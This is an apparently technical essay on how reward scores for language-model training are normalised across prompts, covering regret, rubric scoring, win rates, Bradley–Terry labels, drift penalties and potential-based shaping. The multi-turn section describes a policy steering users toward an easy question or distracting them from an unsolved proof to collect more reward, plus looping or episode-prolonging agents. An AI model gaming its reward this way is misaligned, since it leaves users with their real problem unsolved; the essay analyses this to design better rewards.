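The argument for relative scores starts from the premise that a policy should be judged on what it controls. Suppose one policy receives only H and always gives the best answer, while another receives only E and picks among the three responses at random. Their absolute scores both average 8, although only the second policy could have done better. Regret gives them averages of 0 and −1, and mean subtraction gives them +4 and 0.

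Subtracting a baseline changes the comparison between two policies only when they faced different prompts. If both answer the same set, the baseline shifts both averages by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. Many comparisons do involve different prompts, such as one between last month's model and this month's on whatever users happened to ask.

Judging a policy on what it controls is a reason to shift each prompt's scores, but not to rescale them so that a 5-point gap counts the same as a 1-point gap. A policy doesn't control H's mean of 4, but it does control whether it gives the answer worth 3 or the one worth 8. That choice is worth 5 points to the user, while the corresponding choice on E is worth 1.

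Someone who prefers ranks or standardised scores can reply that, in practice, the gaps between scores are measured, not stipulated. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* warns that Bradley–Terry scores don't automatically correspond to utilities, and a wide spread of scores on one prompt might only reflect strong agreement among labellers about something trivial. If the unit differs arbitrarily from prompt to prompt, dividing scores by their spread may do more good than harm. This defence of rescaling is reasonable when the measurements are poor, but it weakens as they improve and fails for the stipulated values in the example.

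The other premise is that the best possible answer is worth more on some prompts than on others, so it seems unfair to mark down an answer when no better one was possible. The objection is that the best possible answer may be nearly worthless, like the best one-word explanation of the First World War, and scoring it the same as the best answer to an important question hides the difference. But a regret of 0 means only that no better answer was available. Regret is still measured in units of value, so the worst answer loses 2 points on E and 7 on H, and a prompt on which every answer is nearly worthless can never produce much regret.

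A harder problem for regret is that the ceiling is usually unknown. If developers estimate it as the best of three responses sampled from the reference policy, they will miss the 8 on H about 30 percent of the time. They will then estimate the ceiling as 3 or 1, and a later answer worth 8 will score better than the supposed maximum.

The cases for absolute and relative scores conflict less than they seem to. The first requires gaps between scores to reflect benefit, and the second requires a baseline that suits the prompt. Regret or mean subtraction, applied to well-measured values, meets both requirements when comparisons use the same prompts. Only a task that compares answers to different prompts, such as filtering a dataset, also needs the absolute levels of the scores. Ranks and standardised scores need a separate justification, and the best one is distrust of the measured gaps.

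### Ratings, rubrics and win rates

The most familiar attempt at an absolute score is a helpfulness scale, such as 1 to 5 or HelpSteer2's 0 to 4, with the same level descriptions for every prompt. Raters can still take the top level, "perfectly helpful", to mean either that the answer met the user's need or that nobody could have done better. These readings differ on any prompt where even the best possible answer wouldn't fully meet the need. Whitfill and Slocum also note that the gaps between ratings on such scales aren't meaningful, since a 5 isn't necessarily exactly five times as good as a 1. If raters use the scale consistently, it has level comparability, meaning that two answers rated 4 are about equally good. It still lacks full difference comparability, because a rise from 1 to 2 on one prompt needn't be worth as much as a rise from 4 to 5 on another.

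In the last two years many developers have moved from such scales to rubrics, which list separate criteria for each prompt. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses criteria written by physicians and worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model checks which criteria a response meets. The points for those criteria, including any negative ones, are added up and divided by the total of the positive points:

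score = points earned / positive points available

For example, *OPD Before RL* (2026) prints part of the rubric for a prompt from a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A response gets 9 points for instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture and 6 for advice to text less and call more, and it loses 5 if it doesn't say when to seek professional help. If these were the whole rubric, a response that met only the first criterion would earn 9 − 5 = 4 of the 15 available points, for a score of 0.27. Also saying when to seek help would raise the score to 9/15, or 0.60. In a rubric with 50 positive points, the same addition would raise the score by only 0.10.

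This fraction is a difficulty-relative score. A response that meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one scores 1, however easy or hard the prompt and however much the answer is worth. If a rubric's points matched the values in the example, the responses on E would score 7/9, 8/9 and 1, and those on H would score 1/8, 3/8 and 1. The best answers tie, as they do under regret. The score is 1 minus the ratio of regret to the ceiling, so it rescales the gaps between responses as well as shifting their scores. The simplest case is right-or-wrong marking, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats as a rubric with a single criterion. Under that rubric, a correct sum and a correct olympiad proof both score 1.

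Rubric scoring uses the rubric's maximum in place of the best attainable answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) explicitly sets the normalised score to 1 when a response meets every criterion, and its zero point doesn't depend on sampled responses. The score therefore needs no reference policy, but it depends on who wrote the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, guided by a reference answer. If that answer was mediocre, a response can score 1 and still have a lot of room for improvement. Even the best attainable response scores below 1 if no one can meet all the criteria.

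Gunjal and colleagues write that dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weights. This puts rewards on a common range and stops long rubrics from dominating. *V-Rubrics* (2026) normalises its positive criteria in the same way for questions about images. But if responses to two different prompts both score 0.6, each has earned 60 percent of the points available in its own rubric. The responses may not be equally good, and raising each score to 0.7 may not bring equal benefit. *OPD Before RL* warns that absolute scores are not directly comparable across datasets, and the same caution applies between prompts in one dataset whenever their rubrics differ in strictness.

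Averaging the fractions adds a further judgement about how much each conversation should count. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes that the HealthBench average gives each conversation equal weight, however many criteria it has. If a warning about a fatal overdose and advice about posture make up the same share of their respective rubrics, missing either one lowers the average by the same amount.

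Negative points also make a score depend on how the rubric is worded. If the neck-pain rubric gave 5 points for including the warning instead of deducting 5 for omitting it, the posture-only response would earn 9 of 20 points and score 0.45 instead of 0.27, although neither the response nor the standard would have changed. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, proposes adjusting each score by the lowest score its rubric allows, partly to reduce this sensitivity to wording. Scaling the score between the lowest and highest possible totals gives 0.45 under either wording. This makes the score more consistent, but it is still relative to the prompt's own rubric.

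Implementations also differ in how they treat negative scores. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets each negative score to zero, which hides the difference between a bad response and a dangerous one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* keeps negative scores for individual conversations and limits only the final average.

Dividing rubric scores by the points available may not affect training at all. Gunjal and colleagues train with GRPO, which standardises the scores within each prompt. Suppose three responses earn 10, 20 and 30 points from a rubric with 50 available. Their fractions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and their standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Standardising the raw points gives the same numbers, because dividing the points by 50 also divides their standard deviation by 50. *PrismaCoder* likewise describes its normalised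 rubric scores as a consistent reward scale across samples and then standardises them within each prompt. Normalising can still change the relative weight of the code and visual criteria, but any factor common to all the responses to a prompt cancels, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator.

Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Training on a language model's plain ratings from 1 to 10 gave a HealthBench score of 23.9 percent. The score rose to 31.7 percent when the rater was given a reference answer, and to 35.9 percent when it was given a rubric written with the help of a reference answer. GRPO removes differences between prompts in the level and spread of rewards, so better comparability between prompts can't explain these gains. More likely, the rubrics helped the rater tell apart responses to the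 same prompt. The test also used HealthBench's own rubrics, which may favour models trained with rubrics.

A win rate against a reference answer follows the rank rule. Balashankar and colleagues show that a policy's win rate over the reference policy on a prompt is the average rank of its responses. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) concludes that the win rate depends on the reward only through this rank. In the example, always giving the best answer instead of the middle one raises the win rate from 50 to 83 percent on both prompts, although users gain 1 point on E and 5 on H.

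*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that one can compute a win rate against any comparison policy, not only the one that supplied the responses. The choice of policy can greatly change the win rate. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that reports win rates against GPT-4, the model that Whitfill and Slocum trained on plain choices won 3.8 percent of the time, and the one they trained on payments won 5.9 percent. Against a much weaker opponent, both models might have won most of their comparisons with the same answers.

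## What one-turn training needs to compare

The training described so far has one turn, meaning that nothing in a response affects which prompt comes next. In this setting a prompt offset cannot change which policy is best. Adding c(x) to every score for prompt x turns the expected reward V(π) into

V′(π) = V(π) + E_{x∼ρ}[c(x)]

The extra term doesn't contain π, because the prompts come from the same distribution ρ whatever the policy does. Offsets therefore don't change which policy is best, though they can make training noisier when the algorithm estimates its updates from a few responses. If the policy could influence which prompts it faced, offsets could change which policy is best.

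One-turn training therefore doesn't need level comparability. Whether it needs difference comparability depends on what limits the policy.

### When the policy cannot improve everywhere

Suppose a policy could freely learn any response to any prompt. The best policy would give the 9 on E and the 8 on H, and any scores that put each prompt's responses in the right order would lead to it. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which studies how to learn from users with different preferences, states more generally that without a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, two reward functions that order the responses the same way have the same optimal policies. Scores would then not need to be comparable across prompts at all.

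A real policy uses one set of network weights for all prompts, so an update that improves its response to one prompt can worsen its response to another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a training run. The average loss fell, but on 27 percent of the prompts it ended higher than it started. Some of those increases may come from noise or overfitting, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often prompts conflict.

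In the running example, suppose the policy currently gives the response scored 8 on E, the temperature conversion, and the response scored 3 on H, the proof. It has capacity for only one improvement, either from 8 to 9 on E or from 3 to 8 on H.

| Scoring rule | Gain on E | Gain on H | Gain on H ÷ gain on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Value minus best (regret) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
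| Value minus mean | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Standardised | 1.22 | 1.70 | 1.39 |

The first three rules differ only by prompt offsets, so they all favour H five to one. Rank, the quantile rule, favours neither side. Standardisation still favours H, but by much less than the stipulated values do.

The weaker preference matters once the prompts aren't equally common. Suppose E is three times as common as H. Over four typical prompts, improving on E is worth 3 points in total and improving on H is worth 5, so the policy should learn to find the error in the proof. By rank, the totals are 1 for E and 0.33 for H, and by standardised score they are 3.67 and 1.70. Training on either would improve the temperature conversions instead and leave users half a point per prompt worse off on average.

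### One factor for all prompts

In symbols, Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is that two reward functions r1 and r2 put all policies in the same order if and only if

r1(x, y) = a · r2(x, y) + b(x)

where a is positive and the same for every prompt.

If the equation holds, each policy's total score under r1 is a times its total under r2, plus a constant, so the order is the same. Conversely, if the two orders agree, a policy's total score V1 under r1 must be a strictly increasing function f of its total V2 under r2. If a mixture of two policies follows the first with probability λ on every prompt and the second otherwise, its total under either reward function is λ times the first policy's total plus (1 − λ) times the second's. So f preserves weighted averages, and an increasing function that does this must be a straight line, V1 = a·V2 + b. If r1 − a·r2 differed between two responses to the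 same prompt, switching from one to the other would change V1 − a·V2, which must always equal b. The difference can therefore depend only on the prompt.

The factor a is the slope of that one line, so it cannot vary by prompt. If someone divides the scores on H by 10 and leaves those on E alone, the improvement on H falls from 5 points to 0.5, and training favors the 1-point improvement on E instead. Dividing the scores on both prompts by 10 does not change any decision.

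The theorem compares all conceivable policies. When the network can reach only a few, scores with the wrong gaps may still rank the best of those policies highest, as standardised scores do when E and H are equally common. But a developer rarely knows in advance which trade-offs will arise in training.

The theorem also assumes that the value of a policy is a sum over prompts. Whitfill and Slocum derive that sum from four conditions on the developer's preferences between models: the developer can compare any two models, the comparisons are transitive, small changes in probabilities don't cause jumps in preference, and mixing two models in equal proportion with a third doesn't reverse the preference between them. The derivation uses the theory of choice under uncertainty, in which an action has a possible outcome in each state of the world. Here the prompts are the states, the policy is the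 action and the responses are the outcomes. Whitfill and Slocum drop the usual economic assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state, since the same text can be an excellent response to one prompt and useless for another.

The mixing condition is the easiest to doubt. A developer might want a model to give the same legal advice in French as in English, and no way of adding up scores for the separate responses can represent this preference. A developer who cares mostly about the model's worst response would also reject the condition.

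### What choices between responses leave out

Ordinary preference data record only which response is better, not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two models that differ on three prompts. The first avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second has better spelling and style on the other two, so the second wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

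They prove that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always find the best model the network can reach. For example, one model might be better on prompt x1 and another on prompt x2. Two developers could agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison labels would be identical, so any algorithm would choose the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because the new labels would be identical too.

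This result concerns the worst case. If one model were better on both prompts, the comparisons would be enough to identify it. The proof also assumes error-free labels. When labellers make errors, how often they choose each response gives some information about the size of the gap in quality, which is how the Bradley–Terry formula turns choices into scores.

Those numbers are in units of labeller error, however. Let s(x) be the size of the errors on prompt x, so that the probability of preferring y1 is σ((v(x, y1) − v(x, y2))/s(x)). Unlimited comparisons would then teach the reward model

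r(x, y) = v(x, y)/s(x) + c(x)

The offset c(x) is harmless, but the factor 1/s(x) can vary by prompt, and the theorem requires it to be constant. If labellers' errors were five times as large on the proof as on the temperature conversion, the 5-point improvement on H would produce the same difference in reward as the 1-point improvement on E. Larger errors on the proof are plausible because a long proof is much harder to check. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore has difference comparability only if labellers err by similar amounts on every prompt.

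### Training with a penalty for drift

The usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy makes the size of the gaps matter even when the network has capacity to spare. For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

To find the policy that maximises it, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

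r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for r turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum.

An offset c(x) multiplies both Z(x) and every exponential by exp(c(x)/β), so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that reward functions that differ only by an offset have the same optimal policy. Their training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), depends on this. The term β log Z(x) is itself a prompt offset. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, but it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

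Rescaling the scores changes the optimal policy unless the developer rescales β by the same factor. Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy gives two responses with equal probability. If the better response scores 1 point higher, the optimal policy gives it with probability 0.73. Doubling the scores widens the gap to 2 points and raises the probability to 0.88. A scale factor that varies by prompt has the same effect as using a different β on each prompt, so no single β can correct for it.

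With β at 1 and scores equal to the stipulated values, the optimal policy gives the best answer 67 percent of the time on E and 99 percent of the time on H. Adding 4 to H's scores changes neither figure. Halving them lowers H's figure to 90 percent, even though the responses stay in the same order. *The Sign Estimator* notes that once there is a penalty, getting the order right is generally no longer enough.

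In this calculation the policy can learn each prompt separately, so the prompts don't compete for capacity, but they do share a limited amount of drift. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a penalty on drift is equivalent to a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. Under such a limit, the best policy moves furthest on the prompts where a given amount of movement adds the most reward. If one prompt's scores are inflated, the policy moves too far on that prompt, using up drift that would have done more good on others.

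### Asking labellers what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to train on what labellers would pay for each improvement. If w is the most a labeller would pay to get y′ instead of y, training minimises the sum over all pairs of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

Offsets cancel here too, and money is the common unit. For example, one labeller valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper list of common data structures at 6.34. Another improvement, a more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family", was valued at 0.13. If the payments were accurate and covered every pair of responses, this method would always find the best model available.

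A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on plain choices. This shows that the amounts aren't just noise, but one would expect training on payments to help predict payments. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley–Terry formula because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. This objection is weak because the formula's assumption is about errors in judging a given pair, not about how gaps are distributed across pairs.

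Their best test used two models that differed on three prompts, and training adjusted only one number, the proportion in which to mix them. Training on payments favoured the labellers' preferred model 90 percent of the time, and training on choices did so 83 percent of the time. The two methods disagreed in just 48 of the 401 cases, and in those the payments were right 92 percent of the time and the choices 33 percent. These percentages add up to more than 100 because a tie counts as correct for both methods. They imply 12 ties, 32 cases in which only the payments were right and 4 in which only the choices were.

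This is clear evidence that the sums contain information that choices lack. The advantage may be overstated, though, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

A second experiment replaced the labellers with a reward model, treated its scores as the truth, and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on either the exact score gaps or only their signs. Training on the gaps raised the mean reward above the base model's level by 50 percent more than training on signs did. It also achieved a higher reward after 2,000 steps than training on signs did after more than 14,000. So exact gap sizes are very useful, but the experiment doesn't test whether people can supply them.

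The third experiment trained the same kind of model on the real payments. The table shows how often each version favoured the response the labeller preferred.

| Held-out pairs | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by a Claude model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
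| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

This pattern, including the loss on style, is roughly what one would expect if payments directed limited capacity towards the improvements labellers value most. But most of the differences are small, Whitfill and Slocum give no standard errors for them, and guessing would get about half the pairs right. The results also vary a lot with β. At β = 0.01, training on payments got 65 percent of all pairs right and training on choices got 50 percent. At β = 0.25, both got 34 percent, worse than guessing.

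Whitfill and Slocum defend their use of hypothetical sums by noting that, in experimental economics, stated and paid amounts are often not very different. Their theorem also shows that a difference would matter only if it changed the proportions between the gaps. If labellers doubled every sum, the developer could correct for this by changing β. But overstating the value of medical corrections more than that of spelling corrections would distort the trade-offs.

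Researchers can collect real payments in related settings. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) gave participants money to bid for the use of an AI tool together with the chance of a 50-cent reward. A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price rather than their bid. The best bid is therefore what the purchase is worth to the participant, since a lower bid risks missing a worthwhile purchase and a higher one risks overpaying. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a similar procedure for weekly subscriptions to AI assistants. Both studies priced access to a tool, though, and individual responses would be harder to sell this way because a labeller has little reason to buy a better answer to a stranger's question.

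The five labellers agreed about 67 percent of the time on a small shared set. They earned bonuses for agreement, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say. Each pair in the training data came from a single labeller, and Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's sums by their standard deviation to put them on one scale. They justify this with the theorem, but the theorem only allows rescaling by one factor for all prompts, and this procedure applies five, each to a different set of prompts. If the prompts were assigned at random, the division mainly corrects for labellers' personal habits with money. If one labeller got the prompts with the highest stakes, the division shrinks the gaps that should be largest.

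Money is an imperfect measure of value. Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a labeller, which is reasonable for small sums. They also tried labels that don't use money, setting one reference improvement to 1 and asking for the others relative to it. *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of everyday consumer tasks, surveyed what people would pay for AI help with each task and compared the answers with household spending, wages in related occupations and how people reported feeling during the activity. The match was only moderate, with an R² of about 0.4. The outside measures are also crude, so the mismatch doesn't show whether they or the survey answers are wrong. A user's willingness to pay would also leave out harm to anyone else, as in the request for help with a poisoning.

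*ResponseRank* (2025) gets information about strength of preference from signals such as how long an annotator took to choose, without asking for sums. Because many other things affect these signals, it compares them only within groups of similar judgements, such as one annotator's choices in a single session. If a group covers many prompts, the comparisons still help to put those prompts on a common scale.

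### Prompts and people

Economists face the same problem when they compare policies that help some people and hurt others. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one social ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to ask what becomes possible with more information about each person's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels (whether one person is at least as well off as another) from comparisons of units (how one person's gain compares in size with another's).

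A utilitarian ranks options by total welfare, which requires units of welfare to be comparable across people. The ranking doesn't change if we replace each person's welfare W_i with a·W_i + b_i, where a is the same for everyone and b_i can differ. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem uses the same formula, with prompts in place of people. A maximin rule ranks options by the welfare of the worst-off person, which requires levels of welfare to be comparable across people.

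Researchers have already applied social choice theory to benchmarks. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) remarks that ranking systems by their mean score over tasks follows "unspoken utilitarian principles". *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each metric as a voter and mentions that datasets or tasks could be voters instead. Treating the prompts in reward training as people is an analogy, though the arithmetic is the same. A prompt has no welfare, and Whitfill and Slocum say that theirs is not a social choice problem, because they are trying to satisfy one developer's preferences.

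In the trade-off above, the policy ends with values of 9 on E and 3 on H if it learns the first option, and 8 on both if it learns the second. The second option has the higher total (16 against 12) and the higher minimum (8 against 3). Adding an offset of 6 on H changes the first option's values to 9 and 9 and the second's to 8 and 14. The second option's total is still 4 points higher, but the first now has the higher minimum. If every original value v is instead replaced with 3^v, the second option keeps the higher minimum, but the first has the higher total (19,710 against 13,122).

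A developer who wants to protect against the worst outcome can do so without comparable levels by minimising the largest regret, which is how far an answer falls short of the best one available for the same prompt. The first option falls 5 points short on H, while the second falls only 1 point short on E, and adding an offset to either prompt's rewards doesn't change those numbers. Under this rule, a prompt such as the one-word explanation of the First World War also doesn't determine the choice merely because even its best answer is poor. The developer does have to know what the best attainable answer is worth.

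Sen also showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when we can measure the gaps in each person's welfare but have no common unit across people. By analogy, if each prompt had its own unit, even perfect knowledge of the gaps within each prompt would not determine how to trade off E against H.

Adding up ranks avoids the need for a common unit, but the result then depends on which other options are present. When Gordienko and colleagues averaged language models' ranks across three metrics, adding one more model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of 57 subjects. The same can happen with prompts. Suppose the reference policy also gives a fourth answer on E, worth 8.5, and gives all four equally often. Going from 8 to 9 now raises the rank by 0.5 instead of 0.33. Training then favors the improvement on E, although neither improvement has changed.

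Another approach is to give every scale the same spread. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider how someone unsure which moral theory is true could weigh the theories against each other. They note that only differences in value, not levels, need to be comparable between theories. They tentatively recommend rescaling each theory's values to have the same variance, so that theories the person finds equally credible have "equal say". Standardising the scores on each prompt likewise gives every prompt's scores the same variance.

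But it is hard to see why prompts should have equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss the objection that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and that a theory on which little is at stake should count for little. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare. The objection is stronger for prompts, since users often have much more at stake on one prompt than on another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prefer to rescale once across all the decisions a person might face, partly because rescaling within each decision hides that some decisions matter more than others. The equivalent in training is to divide all scores by a single standard deviation for the whole dataset, which keeps the five-to-one preference for H.

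The choice of normalisation is also somewhat arbitrary. Sen called it "dubious" to claim that setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1 is fair, since other rules are just as symmetrical. On E and H, that rule favours the improvement on H by 1.43 to 1. Another rule he mentions sets the worst option to 0 and makes the values sum to 1, which favours H by 1.67 to 1. Equal variance favours it by 1.39 to 1. A collaborator on the variance proposal wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled method had, "in a certain sense", failed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that normalisation may still be useful when there is no fact about how two scales compare. For most prompts, though, how much each improvement would benefit the user determines how the scales compare.

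## When the policy influences which prompts it faces

Prompt offsets are harmless in one-turn training because the policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive. In a conversation it does, since the user's next question depends partly on the last answer. An algorithm that adds up scores over a whole conversation therefore rewards the policy for eliciting high-scoring prompts as well as for answering them well. When the policy can influence which prompts it faces, scores need comparable levels across prompts as well as comparable differences.

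### Steering towards the easy question

Suppose a conversation has two turns. The policy has two possible responses to the user's opening message, both of which score 5 points. One leads the user to ask E, the temperature conversion, and the other leads to H, the question about the proof. If the policy then answers as the reference policy does, it averages 8 on E and 4 on H. The totals are 13 and 9, so summing absolute scores gives the policy 4 more points for steering the user towards the easy question.

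Subtracting each prompt's mean makes the average reward for the second turn 0 on both prompts, which removes the incentive, but only while the policy is no better than the reference policy. A policy that always gives the best answer scores 1 on E and 4 on H after the subtraction, so it gets 3 more points if it steers users towards the hard question. The table shows the extra reward for steering towards E under each rule. A negative number means that steering towards H earns more.

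| Scoring rule on the second turn | Policy answers like the reference policy | Policy always gives the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | +4 | +1 |
| Value minus best (regret) | +3 | 0 |
| Value minus mean | 0 | −3 |
| Rank | 0 | 0 |
| Standardised | 0 | −0.13 |

The first three rules were interchangeable in one-turn training, but here they can lead to different policies.

Whether the policy deserves the 4 points depends on how the user came to ask E. Suppose the user arrived with the proof, and the policy's first response checked every step but one, so that the remaining question was as easy as a temperature conversion. The policy then earned the 4 points by helping the user, and mean subtraction removes that credit. Now suppose the policy instead changed the subject to temperatures, and the user asked about those and forgot the proof. The policy gets the same 4 points even though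 the proof still contains the error.

Even in the second case, the absolute scores are correct for both answers, but their sum leaves out what the user lost by never asking the other question. Mean subtraction avoids rewarding the distraction, but it also gives no credit in the good case. It is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tell the cases apart and expects distraction to be more common.

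A better solution, where possible, is to score the conversation against the user's original goal. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents to use tools while talking to a user, gives a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, whatever route the conversation took. Because the policy doesn't choose the task, an offset on the task cancels, as in the one-turn case. The drawback is that one number for a long conversation doesn't show which turns helped.

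### Potential-based shaping

Let the state s be the conversation so far, including the latest prompt. The policy gives a response a, the user replies, and the conversation moves to a new state s′. The objective is to maximise the expected return G, which is the sum of the rewards R(s, a, s′), with the reward t turns later multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Adding an offset c(s) to every reward adds c(s_0) + γc(s_1) + γ²c(s_2) + … to the return. The policy can't change the first term, but it can influence the others. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of addition that avoids this problem. They choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

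γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each reward. Each later state's potential then enters the return twice, once with a plus sign when the conversation reaches that state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes what remains after T turns as

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The policy doesn't choose the opening state s_0. If the potential is zero when the conversation ends, the return changes only by an amount the policy can't affect, so the best policy doesn't change.

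In the example, suppose γ is 1, the potentials of E and H are their means, 8 and 4, and the other potentials are 0.

| Average scores, first turn + second turn | Steer towards E | Steer towards H |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 5 + 8 = 13 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Value minus mean on the second turn | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Potential-based shaping | 13 + 0 = 13 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

Shaping gives the second turn the same score as mean subtraction does, but it moves the 4 points to the first turn, where the policy made the choice that led to them. A developer can therefore score each turn relative to its difficulty and still reward the policy for leaving the user with an easier problem.

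Shaping doesn't correct errors in the original reward levels, though. If the reward model has an offset of 6 on H, the unshaped totals are 13 for E and 15 for H, and any shaping preserves H's 2-point advantage.

In his slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) shows why the theorem also covers imperfect policies. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every response in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), whichever policy is followed afterward. The gaps between responses don't change, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped rewards is nearly optimal for the original ones.

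Klassen uses the example of a bicycle to show what can go wrong otherwise. The bicycle loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching a goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, going forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle does better by repeating this for ever than by reaching the goal. With potentials that rise by 3 at each step, the move back loses 4 points and the round trip loses 2. Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

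Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added term without the potential-based form changes the best policy in at least one environment. A prompt offset may still be harmless in a particular environment, such as one where every conversation goes through the same prompts.

Developers often stop a simulated conversation at a turn limit while the user is still waiting for an answer. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that a non-zero potential in the last state can change the optimal policy. If training stopped after the first turn of the example, the potentials of 8 and 4 would still favour steering towards E, although nobody had scored an answer to either question. A developer may want this if the potentials are good estimates of the rewards that would have followed, but then the potentials themselves need comparable levels.

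### Which changes keep the order of policies

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem has a counterpart for sequential problems. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) report in *STARC* that two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three changes turns the first into the second: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a single positive constant, and moving reward between the possible next states without changing its expected value. For example, if a response is equally likely to lead to E or H, adding a point when E follows and subtracting one when H follows leaves the expected reward unchanged.

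The one-turn result is a special case. When the conversation ends after one response, γΦ(s′) is zero, so shaping only subtracts Φ(s), a prompt offset that can be any number for each prompt. With more turns, the rewards for reaching a prompt have to balance the offset on it.

Keeping only the best policy the same is less demanding. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition. There must be some function Ψ of the state such that, for every response,

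E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when the response is optimal under the original reward. Scoring every optimal response 0 and every other response −1 satisfies this, with Ψ equal to zero everywhere. Such scores don't distinguish a slightly worse response from a terrible one, however. Skalse and colleagues point out that real training may not reach the optimum, so it may be safer to preserve the order of all policies.

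### Conversations of different lengths

Even adding the same constant to the reward for every prompt can matter if the policy affects how long the conversation lasts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step turns the loss into a gain, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. If people compare segments of equal length by their total reward, we can't infer this constant from their choices, because it adds the same amount to both totals.

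Experiments with simple simulated agents confirm that this problem occurs in practice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studied agents rewarded for imitating demonstrations. Agents whose rewards were always positive failed to learn the tasks and kept going until the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked better when success was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, agents with these rewards ended them sooner but succeeded less often.

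Reward models for language models could cause either problem. HelpSteer2's ratings are never negative, so if a developer sums them over turns, adding a turn never lowers the total. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, and when they are, ending the conversation early raises the total.

### What labellers would have to compare

Many developers have avoided these problems by training chat models one turn at a time. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, observe that the published methods behind ChatGPT, Sparrow and similar systems in effect set γ to 0, which they call "an unexplained decision". With γ at 0, offsets cancel again, but the policy gets no credit for making the user's next question easier, unless the labellers considered that when judging the response.

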